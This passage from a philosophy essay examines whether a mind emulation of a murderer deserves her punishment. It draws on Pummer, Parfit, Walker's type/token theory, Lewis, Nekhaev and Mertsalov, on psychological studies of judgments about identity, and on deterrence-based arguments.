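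Nozick's theory also identifies the biological Ana as the offender, because she has both the mind and the body, while the emulation has only the mind. But it makes the emulation's guilt depend on events that have nothing to do with the murder. If the biological Ana's heart fails during the scan, the emulation becomes her closest continuer and deserves 20 years, but if a nurse revives her, the emulation is innocent. In Variant C, two emulations tie as closest continuer, so neither is Ana and the murder again goes unpunished.

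### Pummer's technicality argument

Pummer thinks these results show that something is wrong with Desert Requires Identity itself. In his example, a man murders an old woman because she cut in front of him at a grocery store. A week later, after the man has sincerely repented, a drunk driver destroys most of his body and splits his brain down the middle. A hospital transplants each half into a cloned body, resulting in two people whom Pummer calls Lefty and Righty. Either half could support the man's whole mental life, so if only one had survived, the person who woke up with it would have been the killer.

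Both halves survive, however, so Lefty and Righty cannot both be the killer. If identity consists in physical or psychological facts, picking one seems arbitrary, because whatever makes Lefty the killer would also make Righty the killer. The natural conclusion is that neither is the killer, so under Desert Requires Identity, neither deserves punishment.

Pummer finds this deeply implausible. He imagines Lefty asking how he can deserve punishment for what someone else did. In most cases that would be a good defence, but here the question has an easy answer. Lefty is the killer's continuer, meaning that he would have been the killer if Righty had not existed. Only a "technicality involving the logic of identity" prevents him from being the killer. Logic may require people to say that Lefty is the killer only if Righty does not exist, but it does not require them to say that Lefty deserves less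 punishment if Righty does.

The argument relies on a principle that Pummer calls Irrelevance of Others, according to which the mere existence of another person cannot change how much someone deserves. Luck can affect how much punishment people actually suffer. If Satan found a bunker in which nothing could hurt him, he would escape punishment, but he would not deserve any less of it. Similarly, it is a matter of luck for Lefty that a surgeon saved Righty. (Pummer goes on to use the same principle in an argument about whether division increases the total punishment deserved.)

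Someone confident in Desert Requires Identity could accept that Lefty and Righty are innocent, conclude that division is impossible, or give up on desert altogether. Pummer suspects that most people who believe in desert would sooner restrict the principle to cases without division. That seems right about his example, where the alternative is to let a murder go unpunished because of a road accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a bank robber who divides into two people, both still thrilled by the getaway and planning to spend the money, and likewise calls it "the wrong answer" that neither could be responsible.

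It is less clear what should replace identity. Pummer says only that continuers may well deserve punishment, and does not commit to a view about which feature makes them deserve it. The obvious candidate is psychological continuity with the offender, whether or not more than one person has it, but this also has problems. Suppose a brain tumour slowly turns a cruel man into a gentle one who shares none of his outlook. The change is gradual enough to preserve psychological continuity, yet many people would hesitate to blame the gentle man. Some philosophers therefore look for an account of what makes a past action someone's own, and treat strict identity as a side issue.

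### Does the argument reach emulations?

Pummer's argument is about people who would have been the killer if no rival had existed. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that any theory on which division is impossible is false. His examples involve halves of a living brain and a person made of liquid metal, but no computer programs. Whether the argument works for an emulation depends on whether the emulation would be Ana if it had no rivals.

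In Variant C, this means deleting one of the two emulations. If psychological continuity with any cause is enough, the remaining emulation is Ana, as in Variant A. Each emulation is then a continuer, so Pummer's reply applies to both, and an offender could not become innocent by having a second copy made.

On the same-organism, same-brain and normal-cause theories, the remaining emulation is still not Ana, either because it is a program or because a scanner produced its memories. That would be true even if it had no rivals, so it isn't a continuer in Pummer's sense, and the fact that it isn't Ana is not a mere technicality. Pummer's answer therefore can't explain how the emulation could deserve punishment for what someone else did.

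The argument does not apply to Variant A, because there is only one successor. Either the emulation is Ana, in which case Desert Requires Identity permits the punishment, or it is not Ana for some reason other than the logic of identity. So the argument rules out escaping punishment by copying, but not by destructive scan, which is more worrying.

Variant B is harder to judge. On Nozick's theory, the emulation would have been Ana if she had died during the scan, so it counts as a continuer, and Irrelevance of Others implies that it deserves what she deserves. Pummer allows for cases like this, in which one successor is the killer and the other only would have been. But his example is persuasive largely because it seems that otherwise nobody would be punished for the murder. In Variant B the biological Ana can go to prison, and it doesn't seem outrageous to leave the emulation unpunished.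 Someone who accepts Irrelevance of Others has to say that it is a mistake to react differently to the two cases.

Animalists can hold the emulation responsible in a different way. The philosopher Eric Olson, who defends animalism, suggests that practical relations such as responsibility may follow psychological continuity even though identity follows the organism. An animalist who agreed could say that Ana is dead but her emulation still deserves punishment for the murder. This position is consistent, but it rejects Desert Requires Identity, and the animalist would need a reason to think that psychological continuity is enough without the original brain. The transplant case doesn't provide one, for the reason given earlier.

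Anger that a murderer would otherwise escape punishment is not evidence that the emulation is the murderer. Loginov examines this inference from anger to identity in a story close to Variant A. An international criminal has her mind transferred into a cloned body, and the old body no longer exists. The new woman digs up the criminal's hidden treasure, pays the state its share and lives well on the rest. Readers want her to be the criminal so that someone can be punished. But a sceptic can agree that the robber deserved condemnation for robbery and still ask why this woman should receive it. If the robber is dead, people can go on condemning her but can no longer punish her.

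### Parfit's extreme argument

Parfit also imagined a criminal with a copy, and he expected readers to side with the copy. In his story, Parfit commits a serious crime before a scanner records his body without destroying it. A machine then builds a living replica, called Backup, from new matter. Parfit, who is about to die, warns Backup to run, but the police catch Backup and a judge gives him a life sentence. The judge accepts that Backup is not Parfit, but holds that the psychological connections between them are enough to make Backup guilty. Backup protests that he did not choose to resemble Parfit and cannot deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed.

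Parfit thought most people would agree with Backup, and Pummer thinks they would not let Lefty off. Both may be right, because the cases differ in two ways. Lefty has half of the killer's own brain, while Backup is made of new matter. Lefty's original no longer exists as a separate person, while Backup's is alive when the two of them talk. The emulation in Variant B resembles Backup in both respects. The emulation in Variant A is made of new matter, like Backup, but has no original alongside it, like Lefty, so people's reactions to those two cases do not settle whether it is guilty.

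Parfit used Backup to reach a much more radical conclusion. He asked why people think Backup is innocent, even though Backup has every psychological connection to Parfit. Those connections have an abnormal cause, a machine instead of a continuing brain, but Parfit expected most people to say that Backup is innocent because he is not Parfit, and to mean something deeper than this difference in causes. They believe in what Parfit called a further fact, an all-or-nothing truth about whether someone is the same person, beyond every physical and psychological connection.

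Parfit denied that there is any deeper fact about personal identity. Pummer sets out the resulting argument that desert requires identity of this deeper kind, that no such identity exists, and that therefore nobody deserves to be punished for anything.

If the argument works, the emulation does not deserve punishment, but neither does Ana, even if no one ever scans her. A defence lawyer therefore could not use it to argue that copies are a special case. The argument also would not affect purposes of punishment that do not depend on desert, such as deterrence and public protection.

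Pummer knows of nobody, including Parfit, whom the argument has persuaded to stop believing in desert. He suspects that people who believe in desert, and who also accept that identity consists only of physical and psychological facts, have no trouble rejecting the first premise. There are good reasons to reject it. When people explain why Ana deserves punishment, they say that she planned the murder, understood what she was doing and is still the jealous woman who did it. All of that remains true if there is no further fact. Most people are also much surer that some murderers deserve punishment than they are of any theory of what desert requires, so they have a reason to drop a theory that implies no one has ever deserved anything.

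In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered two views defensible. One is that nobody deserves punishment if personal identity involves no further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. The other is that psychological connections can support desert even without such a fact. The second view helps the prosecutor, but it makes it harder to explain why Backup should go free.

The second premise is also open to doubt. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, agrees that there may be no good reason at present to believe in facts about identity beyond psychological continuity, but thinks scientists could still discover some. He compares identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people could reasonably have thought that when a mother had had several partners, being the father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA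 then revealed a biological fact that many societies now treat as important in law. A future science of consciousness might similarly lead people to conclude that a person can have only one true successor, or that a program on an ordinary computer never shares the identity of the person scanned. Kent does not predict either discovery. But if courts convicted emulations on the assumption that psychological continuity is all there is to identity, such a discovery could show that they had imprisoned the wrong people.

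### How people judge transfers and copies

Philosophers often appeal to what "most of us" would say about these cases, and psychologists have tested some of those claims. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Sara Weaver and John Turri tested the rule that one person cannot be in two places at once, which is the main reason for the uniqueness clause. They ran six online experiments with 656 participants in total.

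In the first experiment, a man called Derek steps into a "quantum teletransporter" on Earth, leaving no one in his house. Half the participants read that one figure then steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of these, 70% said Derek hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets at the end of the story. In a control story where a figure arrived only on Venus, 2% placed him on both planets. Results were similar when surgeons put the two halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies: 73% said he hugged both women, and 51% placed him in both recovery rooms. In a later version, the two figures spent up to a week apart, and 77% still placed Derek on both planets.

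If jurors think like this, many may see no puzzle in Variant C. They would regard both emulations as Ana, so Desert Requires Identity would give them no reason to acquit either. This view is close to treating a person as a type, which can have many instances.

The last four experiments are also weaker evidence about Ana's case because their two travellers merge again, which her emulations would not do before the trial. The travellers fetch different things from the two planets, usually a shirt and a pair of trousers, and step back into the machine, after which a single man appears on Earth holding both. That ending could lead readers to think of one man running two errands. Between 77% and 88% of the participants who read about two travellers in these experiments placed Derek on both planets, compared with slightly more than half in the two experiments without a reunion. The researchers also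 worded the location question differently, so the reunion may not fully explain the difference.

Another common worry is that people who say someone is "not the same person" may only mean that he has changed a lot. *One but not the same* confirmed in two preregistered studies that this wording can mislead, and recommended looking at how participants use names and pronouns instead. Weaver and Turri's results hold up fairly well against this worry, because their main question was whether "Derek" had hugged his wife and his mother. However, they did not ask whether Derek would be to blame for anything he had done before the trip. They also never tested a case in which the original and a copy exist at the same time, so their results don't bear directly on Variant B.

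A later study, *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023), did ask about a crime. The researchers told 1,500 American adults about a man named John (or a woman, for female participants) whom a court had just fined $2,000 and sentenced to 20 months in prison for cheating on his taxes. Before the sentence begins, John and a stranger called Adam crash their cars, and doctors save both by swapping their brains. Participants divided the 20 months between "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and "Adam's body with John's brain in it", and could also send neither man to prison. To check comprehension, the researchers asked who would now know John's PIN and remember his spouse's birthday, and 77% answered both correctly.

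Among these participants, counting only the question each of them saw first, 41% gave the whole prison term to the man with John's brain and 11% gave it to the man with John's body. The rest answered differently, for example by splitting the months between the two. Answers about the fine were more evenly divided, with 35% making the man with John's brain pay all of it and 26% making the man with John's body pay all of it. In a smaller study about a $2,000 debt, donation or tax penalty, half of those who thought anyone should pay took all the money from the original body's account, and 21% took it all from the account that went with the brain. People seem more willing to charge a debt to the original body than to imprison a body whose new brain did nothing wrong. These results only partly fit Locke's idea of punishment, since 59% of the participants did not give the whole prison term to the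 man with John's brain.

In another study, the researchers compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to make the original body pay a fine or fulfil a work contract, and 40% of them said that John was wherever his body was, compared with 32% of the public. The researchers suggest that people who enforce obligations for a living may prefer a test of identity based on what an outsider can observe. The researchers did not ask the professionals about prison, so the results may be a poor guide to how a judge would sentence an emulation.

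In Hamm's university news report *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (2023), Protzko said that lawyers may have to weigh in if people ever upload their minds. The report's overall result was roughly a third for the body, a third for the mind and a third for splitting the obligation, but these figures don't show the large differences between prison and money.

The main limitation for Ana's case is that a brain swap moves the mind and the brain together. Participants who sent John's brain to prison may have thought that guilt stays with memory and character, or that it stays with the organ itself. People holding these two views would agree about John but disagree about an emulation. Protzko and colleagues did not ask about uploading, copying or a destroyed brain. Their offender had also already been convicted, and his crime was non-violent, so the study does not show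 whether people would put a program on trial for a murder committed by someone whose brain no longer exists.

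## Is an emulation another instance of the same guilty person?

Many participants in Weaver and Turri's experiments were willing to say that one man was on two planets at once. Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, has a theory that makes sense of this answer. He thinks a person is something like a play, which can exist in many copies at once. If he is right, both emulations in Variant C are Ana, and neither can escape punishment by pointing to the other. Unlike Pummer's argument, the theory would also help the prosecutor in Variant A, where there is only one emulation.

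### Hitler's duplicate at Nuremberg

Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, argues that we have good moral reasons to distrust any account of identity on which one person cannot become two, especially in cases of criminal punishment. In his main example, Nazi scientists use an alien machine to make an exact duplicate of Hitler after he has committed crimes against humanity. The original Hitler later kills himself, and the duplicate stands trial at Nuremberg.

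The Russian philosopher Andrei Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, reconstructs the duplicate's defence in six steps:

1. A court should punish someone for a crime only if they are guilty of it.
2. Someone is guilty of a crime only if they are responsible for it.
3. Someone is responsible for a crime only if they actually committed it.
4. So a court should punish someone for a crime only if they actually committed it.
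5. The duplicate did not commit the crimes against humanity.
6. So the court should not punish the duplicate for them.

Step 4 is close to Desert Requires Identity and follows from the first three steps. For step 5, the defence relies partly on an old legal maxim that nobody answers for another person's offence. It also argues metaphysically that the first Hitler and the duplicate are not numerically identical, and that only one of them, the first Hitler, committed the crimes. The duplicate, who did not exist at the time, therefore did not commit them.

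Nekhaev disputes steps 1 and 3 because he thinks the court may punish the duplicate even though the duplicate is not the man who gave the orders. The prosecutors in Walker's story also warn that crime would increase if copies went free. Walker himself disputes step 5 because he wants to show that the duplicate is guilty in the ordinary way. He thinks the duplicate is Hitler in the sense of "is" that matters for guilt.

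### A play and its copies

Walker's argument depends on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" may appear twenty times on a page, but the English language has only one word "the". The single word is a type, and the twenty printed marks are its tokens.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, applies the type/token distinction to *Hamlet*. The play is a type and each copy of it is a token, so two people with different copies are reading the same play. The manuscript in Shakespeare's handwriting disappeared long ago, but people can still read the play because losing that token did not destroy the type.

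Walker uses this to answer the argument that several copies cannot all be the original because they are numerically distinct from one another. He replies that "numerically distinct" could mean either that the copies are different tokens or that they are different types. If they are different tokens, the comparison with *Hamlet* suggests that survival does not require being the same token. If the claim is that they are different types, it is false, since all the copies belong to one type.

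He adds that people who reject branching have trouble with a case in which a machine destroys someone and makes three copies. If they say that none of the copies is the original, he thinks they are just defending the view that a person is a body. If they say that exactly one is, nothing about the copies explains which, so the choice is as arbitrary as a lottery to find the real *Hamlet* among all the world's copies.

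The first half of this dilemma leaves out the uniqueness theory, on which personal identity requires unique psychological continuity, whatever its cause. On that theory, none of the three copies is the original, but a single copy would have been, which is impossible on any body theory.

Walker's paper is mainly about whether people have reason to upload themselves. He assumes that computers can be conscious and that a scan can capture everything important in the brain. He argues that body theories are right about tokens and psychological theories are right about types, so a destructive scan destroys the token and preserves the type. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the person gains.

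To show that people care about the type, Walker imagines aliens who foresee that within twelve hours you will have a massive stroke that damages your memory and intelligence but leaves you alive. The aliens can make an exact replica of you except with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Most people he asked preferred that the replica survive, although most would refuse to step into a similar machine just to avoid three weeks of space travel.

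In Variant A, this theory implies that the emulation is a different token of the same type as the murderer. In Variant C, both emulations are tokens of Ana, so neither can use the other as a defence. Starting or deleting another copy would not affect anyone's guilt, which is a clear advantage over the uniqueness theory.

Variant B is harder for Walker's view. He discusses a case of Parfit's in which a scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth and a replica appears on Mars. Walker says the man on Earth has the stronger claim to be Parfit because he is both the same type and the same token, whereas the replica is only the same type. But if being the same token strengthens someone's claim to be Parfit, a defence lawyer could argue that guilt also requires it, and that only the biological Ana, whose hands killed the rival, meets that requirement.

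The stroke case does not refute this lawyer's argument, because it shows only what people want for their own future. Someone might reasonably hope to live on as a replica without thinking that a replica can deserve punishment. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins objects that exact similarity is not identity. Walker answers that it sounds perverse to say that he and Hopkins read exactly similar plays, rather than the same play, when they both read *Hamlet*. He adds that even if Hopkins is right, exact similarity may be all that people want in cases like the stroke.

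This fallback may be enough for a patient choosing between two bodies, but it doesn't justify punishment, because nobody deserves 20 years in prison for being exactly like a murderer. To justify convicting the duplicate at Nuremberg, Walker needs the stronger claim that the duplicate literally is the person who committed the crimes.

### Two offenders in one body

The philosopher David Lewis offered a different way to make both successors guilty. He thought of a person as made up of many short-lived stages and stretched out in time, as a road is stretched out in space. Two roads can run together for a few miles and then separate. Similarly, Lewis held that when one person seems to become two, there were two people all along, who shared every stage up to the division.

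On Lewis's theory, two people shared Ana's body on 1 March in Variant C, and both killed the rival. One continues as the first emulation and the other as the second. The defence therefore could not complain that either was being held responsible for someone else's act. A court could convict both emulations without giving up Desert Requires Identity or treating people as types.

According to Nekhaev, Walker accepts that Lewis's view is a real alternative to his own but rejects it because he thinks it has serious practical drawbacks, since it makes counting the people in one place difficult. A witness to Ana's crime would say that one woman attacked the rival, but on Lewis's view there were two. If a technician starts a third emulation from the same scan ten years later, there were three. Nobody present on 1 March could have known how many people were committing the murder. This could affect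 the charge, since some legal systems treat a killing by a group as more serious than a killing by one person.

Lewis answered this kind of worry by comparing people to roads. A pedestrian who crosses where two named routes run together crosses only one road, and it is natural to count that way when asked how many roads there are to cross. A jury could likewise say that there was one attacker in the room, because the two people shared a single stage at the time. That seems good enough for a criminal court, because the jury must decide whether this defendant killed the victim, and it can do so without knowing how many other defendants may turn up later.

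Nekhaev thinks a worse problem is that the theory does not distinguish division from duplication. When an amoeba divides, or when surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, each successor gets part of the original. The alien machine leaves the first Hitler as he was and builds a second man separately. Nekhaev concludes that the duplicate's first stage is when he comes out of the machine, so the two men share no stages. The duplicate would then have been absent when the first Hitler gave his orders, and step 5 of the defence would stand.

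If Nekhaev is right, an emulation can't be guilty under Lewis's theory either, since no part of Ana's brain ends up in the computer. But he assumes that stages of one person must share matter, whereas Lewis requires only the right kind of psychological continuity and connection between them. If a scan preserves this, the emulation's stages and Ana's stages on 1 March are parts of one person, even though the emulation runs on chips instead of cells. Otherwise, the emulation is not Ana, even when it has no rival. Two successors could therefore both be guilty under Lewis's theory, but the theory doesn't determine whether a scan produces a successor at all.

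### Jaywalking before the trial

Walker thinks a duplicate of Hitler can be Hitler without being guilty of everything that any Hitler does. In Walker's example, the original jaywalks after the copying, on the day before the trial opens. Walker says the duplicate is responsible for the crimes against humanity but not for the jaywalking.

This seems right. If the biological Ana in Variant B robs a bank a month after her scan, nobody would charge the emulation with it. Variant D has the same structure, because the murder itself comes after the scan.

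Walker's explanation, as Nekhaev reports it, is that the two offences have different causal histories. The first Hitler committed his great crimes before the duplicate existed, but he jaywalked when the duplicate was already a separate man who had done nothing to cause the offence. Taken literally, this would also excuse the duplicate for the Holocaust, which he did nothing to cause either. Walker presumably means that the great crimes, unlike the jaywalking, belong to the history from which the machine made the duplicate.

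Nekhaev then changes the story in three ways and works out what Walker would have to say about each.

- The duplicate dies shortly after the jaywalking, and the first Hitler uses the machine to make a new one. The new duplicate is responsible for both the crimes against humanity and the jaywalking.
- An army truck almost hits the first Hitler as he crosses the road. He is so shaken that he orders a spare copy at once, but he is not available for copying, so the scientists copy the existing duplicate instead. The copy of the copy is responsible for the crimes against humanity but not for the jaywalking.
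- Seconds after the jaywalking, lightning strikes a tree near the bunker, and by pure chance the tree's molecules form an exact copy of Hitler. This chance duplicate is responsible for nothing.

Nekhaev asks why tokens of the same type should differ so much in guilt. In each of the first two stories, a machine makes a new token of Hitler shortly after the jaywalking, but only one of these tokens inherits guilt for the offence. The lightning duplicate matches the first Hitler in every detail, including apparent memories of giving the orders. If resemblance is enough to make something a token of a type, the duplicate seems to be as good a token as any other, yet it inherits no guilt.

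He makes the same point with a novel. Suppose F. Scott Fitzgerald owns the only copy of *The Great Gatsby*, and a friend copies it. Fitzgerald then revises his copy, and someone else copies the friend's. There are now three copies, and only Fitzgerald's contains the changes. If the two unrevised copies are no longer copies of *The Great Gatsby*, then by the same reasoning the duplicate would stop being a token of Hitler when the first Hitler crossed the road. If all three are still copies of the novel, then copies of one work can have separate histories, and we can't infer which changes something contains from the fact that it is a copy.

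Walker could answer much of this by adding descent as a condition. A token would then be guilty of an act only if it belonged to the same type as the token that did it and descended, through ordinary survival or copying, from that token as it was after the act. This rule gives the expected result in all three stories. Machine copies made from the first Hitler after the jaywalking inherit the guilt, copies made from the earlier duplicate do not, and the lightning duplicate inherits none because it descends from nobody. Scholars of old texts similarly expect a scribe's mistake to appear in copies made from his manuscript but not in copies made from an earlier one.

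The rule is sensible, but it now depends mostly on descent, which is a relation between particular individuals (tokens). Nekhaev concludes that a court might as well trace the history of those individuals and ignore the type.

Some philosophers would question the acquittal of the lightning duplicate. Nekhaev describes a group of theories, which he calls psychological sequentialism, on which a later person can inherit an earlier person's guilt without any causal link between them, as long as their minds match and they exist close together in time. If one bolt of lightning destroyed Hitler and another produced an exact match on the same spot a moment later, the new man would take over his guilt. Nekhaev points out that these theories have trouble when the original and the copy are both alive. Their supporters generally treat the original as the better candidate for punishment while he lives,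 so the duplicate becomes punishable only when the first Hitler shoots himself. But the suicide leaves the duplicate with the same mind and past as before.

### How guilt could reach the copy

Nekhaev's more basic objection is that types are abstract. The play *Hamlet* has no location and cannot knock anything over, although a printed copy can. If Hitler is a type, only its first token signed orders and started a war. It is unclear how the type could become responsible for those acts and make a second token responsible too. Nekhaev considers two ways this might happen and rejects both.

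On one account, responsibility for the crimes is part of what defines the type Hitler, as the line "To be, or not to be" is part of what defines *Hamlet*. Every token would then be guilty simply because it is a token. But then nobody could have been a token of Hitler without being responsible for these crimes, even if the Holocaust had never happened. The result for Ana is equally strange. If guilt for the murder helps define her type, either she was already guilty of it as a child or that child was not a token of Ana.

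On the other account, the type is innocent until one of its tokens commits a crime, and then it passes the guilt on to the others. Nekhaev compares this to a magic lift that carries guilt up to heaven from one token and brings it down to another. He says people usually attribute an acquired property to a type only if all its tokens have acquired it. To show that the type Hitler is guilty, the prosecution would first have to show that all its tokens are guilty, including the duplicate, whose guilt is what the prosecution is trying to prove.

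People sometimes attribute one member's act to the whole kind. They say that man first walked on the Moon in July 1969 because Neil Armstrong walked on it then, but it doesn't follow that anyone else shares responsibility for the moonwalk by being human.

Walker has a good answer to the complaint that types cause nothing. In his 2011 paper, he says he is not committed to abstract objects as a special kind of thing. Nominalists deny that such objects exist, but they can still explain why two people with different books are reading the same play, and Walker would accept whatever explanation works for plays. Calling the emulation the same person as Ana could then mean that it stands in the right relation to the woman who killed the rival, so nobody would have to blame an abstract object.

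It is harder to explain how guilt passes from one token to another. Copying a manuscript preserves its content but not its physical history. If the author libelled a neighbour in it, every faithful copy contains the libel. But if the author wrote it by hand and spilled wine on it, the copies are neither stained nor handwritten by the author.

Ana's jealousy, her plan and her memory of the attack are like the libel, since a good scan would reproduce them. Having killed someone seems more like the wine stain. Walker could say that guilt depends only on mental content, but then the lightning duplicate would be as guilty as the first Hitler. He could instead say that people, unlike books, inherit what their earlier tokens did. That may be true, but the comparison with *Hamlet* doesn't support it, so he would need a separate argument about what makes a past act someone's own.

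Walker also argues that theories of identity without branching lead to bad results in criminal law. In 2011 he suggested that if the metaphysical arguments about identity are evenly balanced, society may choose between theories on practical grounds, and he worried that killers would use replicating machines to escape punishment. He did not defend the assumption that practical ethics can settle a question about identity. A defendant could object that the court is identifying him as Hitler to avoid a bad practical result.

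### Doing without types

Two other replies to Walker appeared in the same Russian journal as Nekhaev's. Kochnev's *Punish no clone* (2023) discusses the type-token theory's difficulties with how artworks and people exist over time, and proposes an alternative based on Parfit's ideas.

Time is a problem for this theory because people change every day, while the text of a play can stay the same for centuries. If a type is an exact pattern, Ana belonged to a different type before she had the memory of the murder, and the theory cannot explain why the woman who planned the crime and the woman arrested for it are the same person. If the pattern is loose enough to cover her from childhood to old age, it might also cover people who merely resemble her. Walker could say that a person is more like a work that its author keeps revising, with each version growing out of the one before. But that is very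 close to the psychological continuity theory, which he wanted to improve on.

Under an approach in Parfit's spirit, a court that knew what the duplicate remembers, what he values and how the machine produced him would have nothing further to discover about his identity. It would not need to decide whether he is really Hitler, but it would still have to decide whether those facts are enough for guilt, which Parfit's own work leaves open.

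Andrey Mertsalov, of the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, agrees with Walker that the duplicate is to blame, but thinks that types are unnecessary. *In defence of the standard psychological theory* (Mertsalov, 2023) argues that Walker's approach is untenable and that the usual psychological theory can already handle branching. Mertsalov explains how it does so in *Advantages of a psychological approach to personal identity*, also from 2023.

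For Mertsalov, it makes sense to blame someone only if the act expresses something about the person's will, such as greed or contempt for others, and the person has the abilities that make someone a moral agent. Because blame usually comes after the act, he thinks the person blamed must also be psychologically continuous with the person who acted, and must still have both those abilities and the quality of will that the act expressed.

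Mertsalov thinks blame does not require that only one person be continuous with the wrongdoer. He says that copying Hitler would produce two Hitlers, not one Hitler and one innocent man. Both would be continuous with the man who gave the orders and would still have the hatred those orders expressed, so it would be just as appropriate to blame the copy as the original.

This theory also explains the jaywalking case more simply than Walker's does. The first Hitler jaywalked after the copying, so the duplicate's mental history includes the crimes against humanity but not the jaywalking, and the duplicate is not continuous with the jaywalker. A copy that the machine makes from the first Hitler after the jaywalking is continuous with the jaywalker. The lightning duplicate has no mental history before the lightning, so it is innocent if continuity requires a causal connection.

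Mertsalov gives a defence lawyer little reason to abandon step 3. He admits that it may seem wrong to blame copies that did not exist at the time of the act, but replies that this reaction comes from reading "the same person" as numerical identity. The lawyer thinks that reading is correct, and can point to the sympathy Parfit expected people to feel for Backup, his imagined replica. Mertsalov's account shows that someone who believes continuity is enough for blame can convict the duplicate without believing in person-types. People who think responsibility requires something more will still not blame Backup.

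The account also allows two copies to come to deserve different amounts of blame. Mertsalov imagines a greedy man called Tom who acts selfishly and later gives half of his brain to each of two recipients. Only a recipient who keeps both Tom's greed and his moral abilities is open to blame for the selfish act. In Variant C, one emulation might come to be horrified by the murder and lose the malice behind it while the other stayed proud of it, and only the proud one would be a proper target of blame. Criminal courts, however, still convict an ordinary murderer who sincerely reforms before the trial, though he may get a shorter sentence. Mertsalov is writing about when people may resent or condemn one another, so a prosecutor would need some other reason for convicting the remorseful emulation.

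## Could it be right to punish an emulation that is not the offender?

Suppose a court decides that Ana died on 8 March and that her emulation is somebody else. A prosecutor might still seek the 20-year sentence, arguing that it would deter other offenders or that responsibility can pass from one person to another. These arguments do little to justify imprisoning the emulation, but they better justify smaller demands, such as a claim on the money it inherited from Ana.

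On one common definition, the sentence would not count as punishment. The philosophers Antony Flew, Stanley Benn and H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as something an authority does to an actual or supposed offender for that person's own offence. Nekhaev prefers Matthew Altman's definition, on which punishment is a burden that a recognised authority places on a particular person because somebody, not necessarily that person, broke a rule. Altman's definition is more useful here, because the emulation would spend the same 20 years in a cell whether or not the sentence counted as punishment.

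### Whom would the sentence deter?

The prosecutors in Walker's Nuremberg story argue that if the duplicate goes free, crime will rise sharply, perhaps catastrophically. They say society must prevent this, so the court must punish the duplicate. The argument does not depend on the duplicate's guilt, so it needs no theory of identity.

The argument follows the usual utilitarian reasoning about punishment. Suppose a sentence lowers expected total well-being by *s*, mostly through the prisoner's suffering, but prevents crimes that would have lowered it by *s\**. A simple utilitarian thinks the sentence is justified if *s* is less than *s\** and no better option is available. The emulation's suffering counts towards *s* exactly as Ana's would, and who killed the rival is not part of the calculation.

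The size of *s\** depends on what offenders expect. An offender who believes she will wake up as the emulation will fear its prison sentence as her own, whether or not she is right about surviving. One who thinks a destructive scan would kill her has little reason to use it to escape punishment, so the threat would deter the people most tempted to try. There may be many of them, since most of the people Walker asked about his stroke case wanted their replica to survive instead of their damaged body.

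Other offenders might not expect to survive, but might care about the emulation as they would about a child. Threatening the emulation would deter them too, but so would threatening their children. Some dictatorships have imprisoned dissidents' relatives to deter dissent. If the emulation is not Ana, jailing it because Ana cared about its future is wrong for the same reason that jailing her daughter would be.

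The state could also threaten to seize the scan before anyone runs it. Ana would lose the future she had hoped for, but no emulation would suffer. Even a utilitarian should prefer this to prison if it deters crime equally well. It would not help if the emulation was already running, or if Ana had sent the file to a country that would not hand it over.

### Knowingly punishing the innocent

The standard objection to the deterrence argument is that it would justify jailing any innocent person if enough good came of it. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, John Lemos raises a similar worry about theories that keep criminal punishment but deny that anyone deserves it. He argues that these theories could lead to punishing more people who have committed no crime.

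Defenders of deterrence have several replies to the objection that it would justify punishing the innocent. Nekhaev says that hardly any utilitarian has accepted this conclusion, except possibly the eighteenth-century Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, and that most deterrence theories limit whom the state may punish. Others reply that punishing people known to be innocent would not deter anyone. If a state executed citizens at random, regardless of guilt, obeying the law would not make them any safer.

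The American philosopher John Rawls gave a related reply in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which Walker lists among his references in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*. Rawls asked readers to imagine a permanent institution whose officials could frame an innocent person whenever they thought it would benefit society. Nobody could then trust a guilty verdict, and everyone would have reason to fear being framed. So even if framing one person would do some good, a utilitarian has strong reasons not to set up the institution.

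These replies protect ordinary scapegoats but do little for emulations. A law that punished the emulations of murderers could be completely public, and it would deter people because they knew about it. The punishments would follow actual murders, so they would not be random, and citizens who were not emulations would have nothing to fear from the law. Emulations are protected instead by the moral principle that the state must not knowingly make an innocent person suffer to influence others. Anyone who accepts that principle has to reject the deterrence argument, even if all its predictions are correct. Nekhaev thinks Walker saw that the argument was unconvincing by itself and developed the type theory to show that the duplicate was guilty.

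Another response is that courts already punish innocent people. Nekhaev cites estimates that between 0.5% and 7.9% of US criminal cases end in a wrongful conviction. He also imagines that Hitler, as Berlin falls, removes an implanted chip that distinguishes him from his innocent duplicate. The judges cannot tell the two apart, so they must convict both or acquit both. For anyone who would acquit, Nekhaev adds a second guilty Hitler, then a third, and so on. He thinks that at some point almost everyone would convict, because letting hundreds of mass murderers go seems worse than punishing one innocent man.

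That may be right, but it is about accepting a risk of error in order to punish the guilty. In Variant A, the emulation is the only defendant, and the court has already concluded that it is not the murderer. The court would therefore be convicting it knowingly, rather than by mistake while pursuing someone else.

### Responsibility without identity

David Shoemaker, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on identity and ethics discussed earlier, thinks the court has been asking the wrong question, a view he set out in *Responsibility without Identity* (2012). Nekhaev counts him among the philosophers who hold that being the same person over time is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility.

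In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker argues that a person can be responsible for a past action only if it is their own, and that each theory of identity gives the wrong account of this ownership. If a surgeon copied another person's memory of a wrong into a man's brain, it would be silly to think that the wrong had become his. A brain injury might break a woman's psychological continuity with her past but leave one central part of her character intact, and an earlier act that came from that part could still be hers. Shoemaker suggests explaining ownership without numerical identity. Both successors of the bank robber who divides could then own the robbery.

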